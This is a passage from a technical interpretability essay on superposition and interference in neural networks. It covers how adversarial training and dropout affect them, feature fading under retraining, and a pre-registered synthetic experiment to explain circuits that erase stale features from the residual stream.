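Interference could explain how adversarial attacks turn many small changes into a large error. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and an attacker changes each of those 100 by 0.01 in the direction that raises the first feature's measured value. Each change adds only 0.001, but together they add 0.1. If the signs of the changes were random, the total would typically be about 0.01 in size. A negative bias that filters out ordinary interference could therefore fail against an attack.

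In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability by training 30 toy networks to copy 100 features through a 20-dimensional layer. Each feature was active on between 10% and 100% of inputs. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs with opposite directions.

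They then trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the networks they compared most closely, ordinary training left about twice as much interference on average as adversarial training. The evidence for ResNet18, an image classifier, is weaker because they had no direct measure of superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust models more accurately, but something else about those models might make them easier to reconstruct.

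Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They estimated how many features a layer uses from each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Dividing the number of features, $F$, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In image classifiers with only two classes, adversarial training raised $F$ by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it reduced $F$ by up to 60%. Small networks tended to lose features, while large ones gained them.

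The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Gorton and Lewis used a toy network with five features per dimension and ResNet18 models that classified images from ImageNet, a demanding dataset. Bereska and colleagues would also expect a reduction under these conditions. The measures differ too. If four features have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, $F$ is about 2.6, and if the shares become equal, it rises to 4. Superposition by this measure increases by more than half, even if the features' directions and overlaps stay the same.

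Adversarial training is a poor way to reduce interference on purpose unless the experimenter also measures the overlaps between features. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks may show that interference exists, but a vulnerable network can still contain circuits that correct ordinary interference well. A more useful experiment would ablate a circuit suspected of correcting interference and compare the result with other ablations that produce the same loss on ordinary inputs, checking whether small attacks are more effective after the suspected circuit is removed than after the others.

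Dropout is a more targeted way to study redundancy. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to half, with the sharpest drops in narrow networks. They suggest that with dropout, each feature needs copies on several neurons, which leaves less room for other features. If so, backups take up a measurable amount of capacity.

### What retraining does to the features

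If an eraser is reset and the network continues training, the features may change along with the circuit. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such changes that can make a network lose an old skill while learning a new one. A feature can lose capacity, or its direction can change while the components that read it still use the old direction. Retraining those components can repair the second kind of damage, but no later layer can fully repair the first.

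A feature can lose capacity when its vector gets shorter, even if its angle to the others stays the same. Masip and colleagues call this fading. For example, if two feature vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, each feature has a capacity of 0.8. Halving the length of one reduces its capacity to 0.5 and raises the other's to 0.94. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in turn, then tried to restore its performance on earlier pairs by realigning the final classifier with the moved features. This worked for the first pair but hardly at all for the others, so they conclude that fading caused most of the forgetting.

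*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) found that, in networks trained on synthetic data with known features, the features most at risk of being forgotten were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features lasted even when they overlapped with many others, so overlap alone doesn't determine what a network forgets.

An experiment that resets an eraser should retrain the readers separately before attributing any loss to a lack of capacity. If the eraser had been protecting features from interference, we would expect weak, heavily overlapped features to degrade first. Masip and colleagues show that weight decay can make features fade when the new data don't use them. Switching off weight decay therefore removes the pressure to keep weights small and also changes which features survive.

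### A decisive experiment

A synthetic task could separate the explanations more cleanly than a language model because the experimenter decides when content becomes stale. The proposed network has one residual stream and two sets of 64 features, A and B, each either on or off. It has to report set A first and set B later:

1. The network writes set A to the stream.
2. A first reader, a layer of 64 ReLU neurons, reports which features in A are on. From this point on, A is stale.
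3. A middle layer with 256 neurons reads the stream and adds its output to it.
4. A second reader reports which features in B are on.

Both readers send their results to the output, not back into the stream, so the middle layer can affect the second answer only through the second reader. The targets are the true feature values, which avoids a mixing term like the one that made the first test of compressed computation misleading.

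Set B arrives either early, together with A, or late, just after the middle layer. If an eraser exists to free room, it should appear mainly when B arrives late, because only then does new content follow A. If it corrects interference, it should appear in both cases.

The main comparison uses streams of 32, 64, 96, 128 and 192 dimensions. With 64 dimensions, if B arrives late, the network can give every feature in A its own dimension, erase A, and then do the same for B. Without erasure, the 128 features must share 64 dimensions, and if their directions have length 1, each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to at least 1 on average. With 128 or more dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension without erasure.

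The other conditions are the density of the features (5% or 20% active), weight decay (on or off), and the middle layer (ordinary, with an added erase gate, or missing). With 20 seeds for every combination, there are 2,400 networks, the largest with about 150,000 weights. The networks without a middle layer show how low the loss can get when no eraser was available during training.

Before comparing results, the experimenter should check that width has the intended effect. Shi and colleagues define a suitable measure, the packing degree, which is the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to a given accuracy. They also distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity, so the experimenter should state which one they mean when reporting the experiment.

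To measure erasure, the experimenter turns one feature in A on and off while keeping the others fixed. Let $w_i$ be the resulting change in the stream before the middle layer and $\Delta_i$ the change in the middle layer's output. The score is

$$E_i = 1 - \frac{\|w_i + \Delta_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2}$$

The score is 1 if the middle layer removes the feature completely and 0 if it leaves the feature alone. A constant output doesn't affect the score, because it is the same whether the feature is on or off. Writing new content in the feature's place lowers the score. For example, if the layer removes a feature of length 1 but replaces it with a perpendicular vector of length 0.75, the score is 0.44.

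The experimenter then ablates the middle layer and runs the rescue test by deleting A from the stream by hand. Two extra sets of runs cover explanations that the basic design excludes. The first adds normalisation before the second reader, so the length of the stream matters, and the second adds a direct linear readout of the stream to the second answer. A third set uses dropout in the middle layer to test for redundancy.

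The experimenters should decide in advance how they will interpret each result. For example, they could define "erasure" as an average score above 0.5 in at least 16 of 20 seeds.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Erasure at 64 dimensions with late arrival only, at least halved at 192, with rescue above 80% | Freeing room |
| Erasure at 64 dimensions with both arrivals, at least halved at 192, with rescue above 80% | Correcting interference |
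| Erasure only with normalisation, and restoring the stream's usual length repairs the ablation | Regulating other components |
| With dropout, two groups of neurons can each do the whole job, but without it only one such group forms | Redundancy |
| Erasure only with weight decay, at the same training loss as without it | Weight economy |
| Erasure in some seeds, but no lower loss than in networks without a middle layer | By-product |
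| Erasure only when the answer includes a direct readout of the stream | Direct prediction |

The 0.5 threshold may be too strict for early arrival, where the middle layer has to remove A while B already overlaps with it. Experimenters could build an eraser by hand to find out what score is achievable, then adjust the threshold before training the networks they intend to analyse. More than one explanation could also be right. For example, if erasure appears with both early and late arrival but is much stronger with late arrival, freeing room and correcting interference probably both contribute.

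A clear result would show which pressures are sufficient to create an eraser, but not which ones created the erasers in language models. Finding that out would require repeating the comparison in small language models the size of those Zhang and colleagues trained: one with a single stream, one with four streams that don't mix, and one with built-in erasure. Natural text probably contains more features than any of these streams can hold, so the capacity explanation predicts that learned erasure would decline but not disappear. If the erasers stayed equally strong in all three models, it would be hard to argue that their main purpose is to free room.
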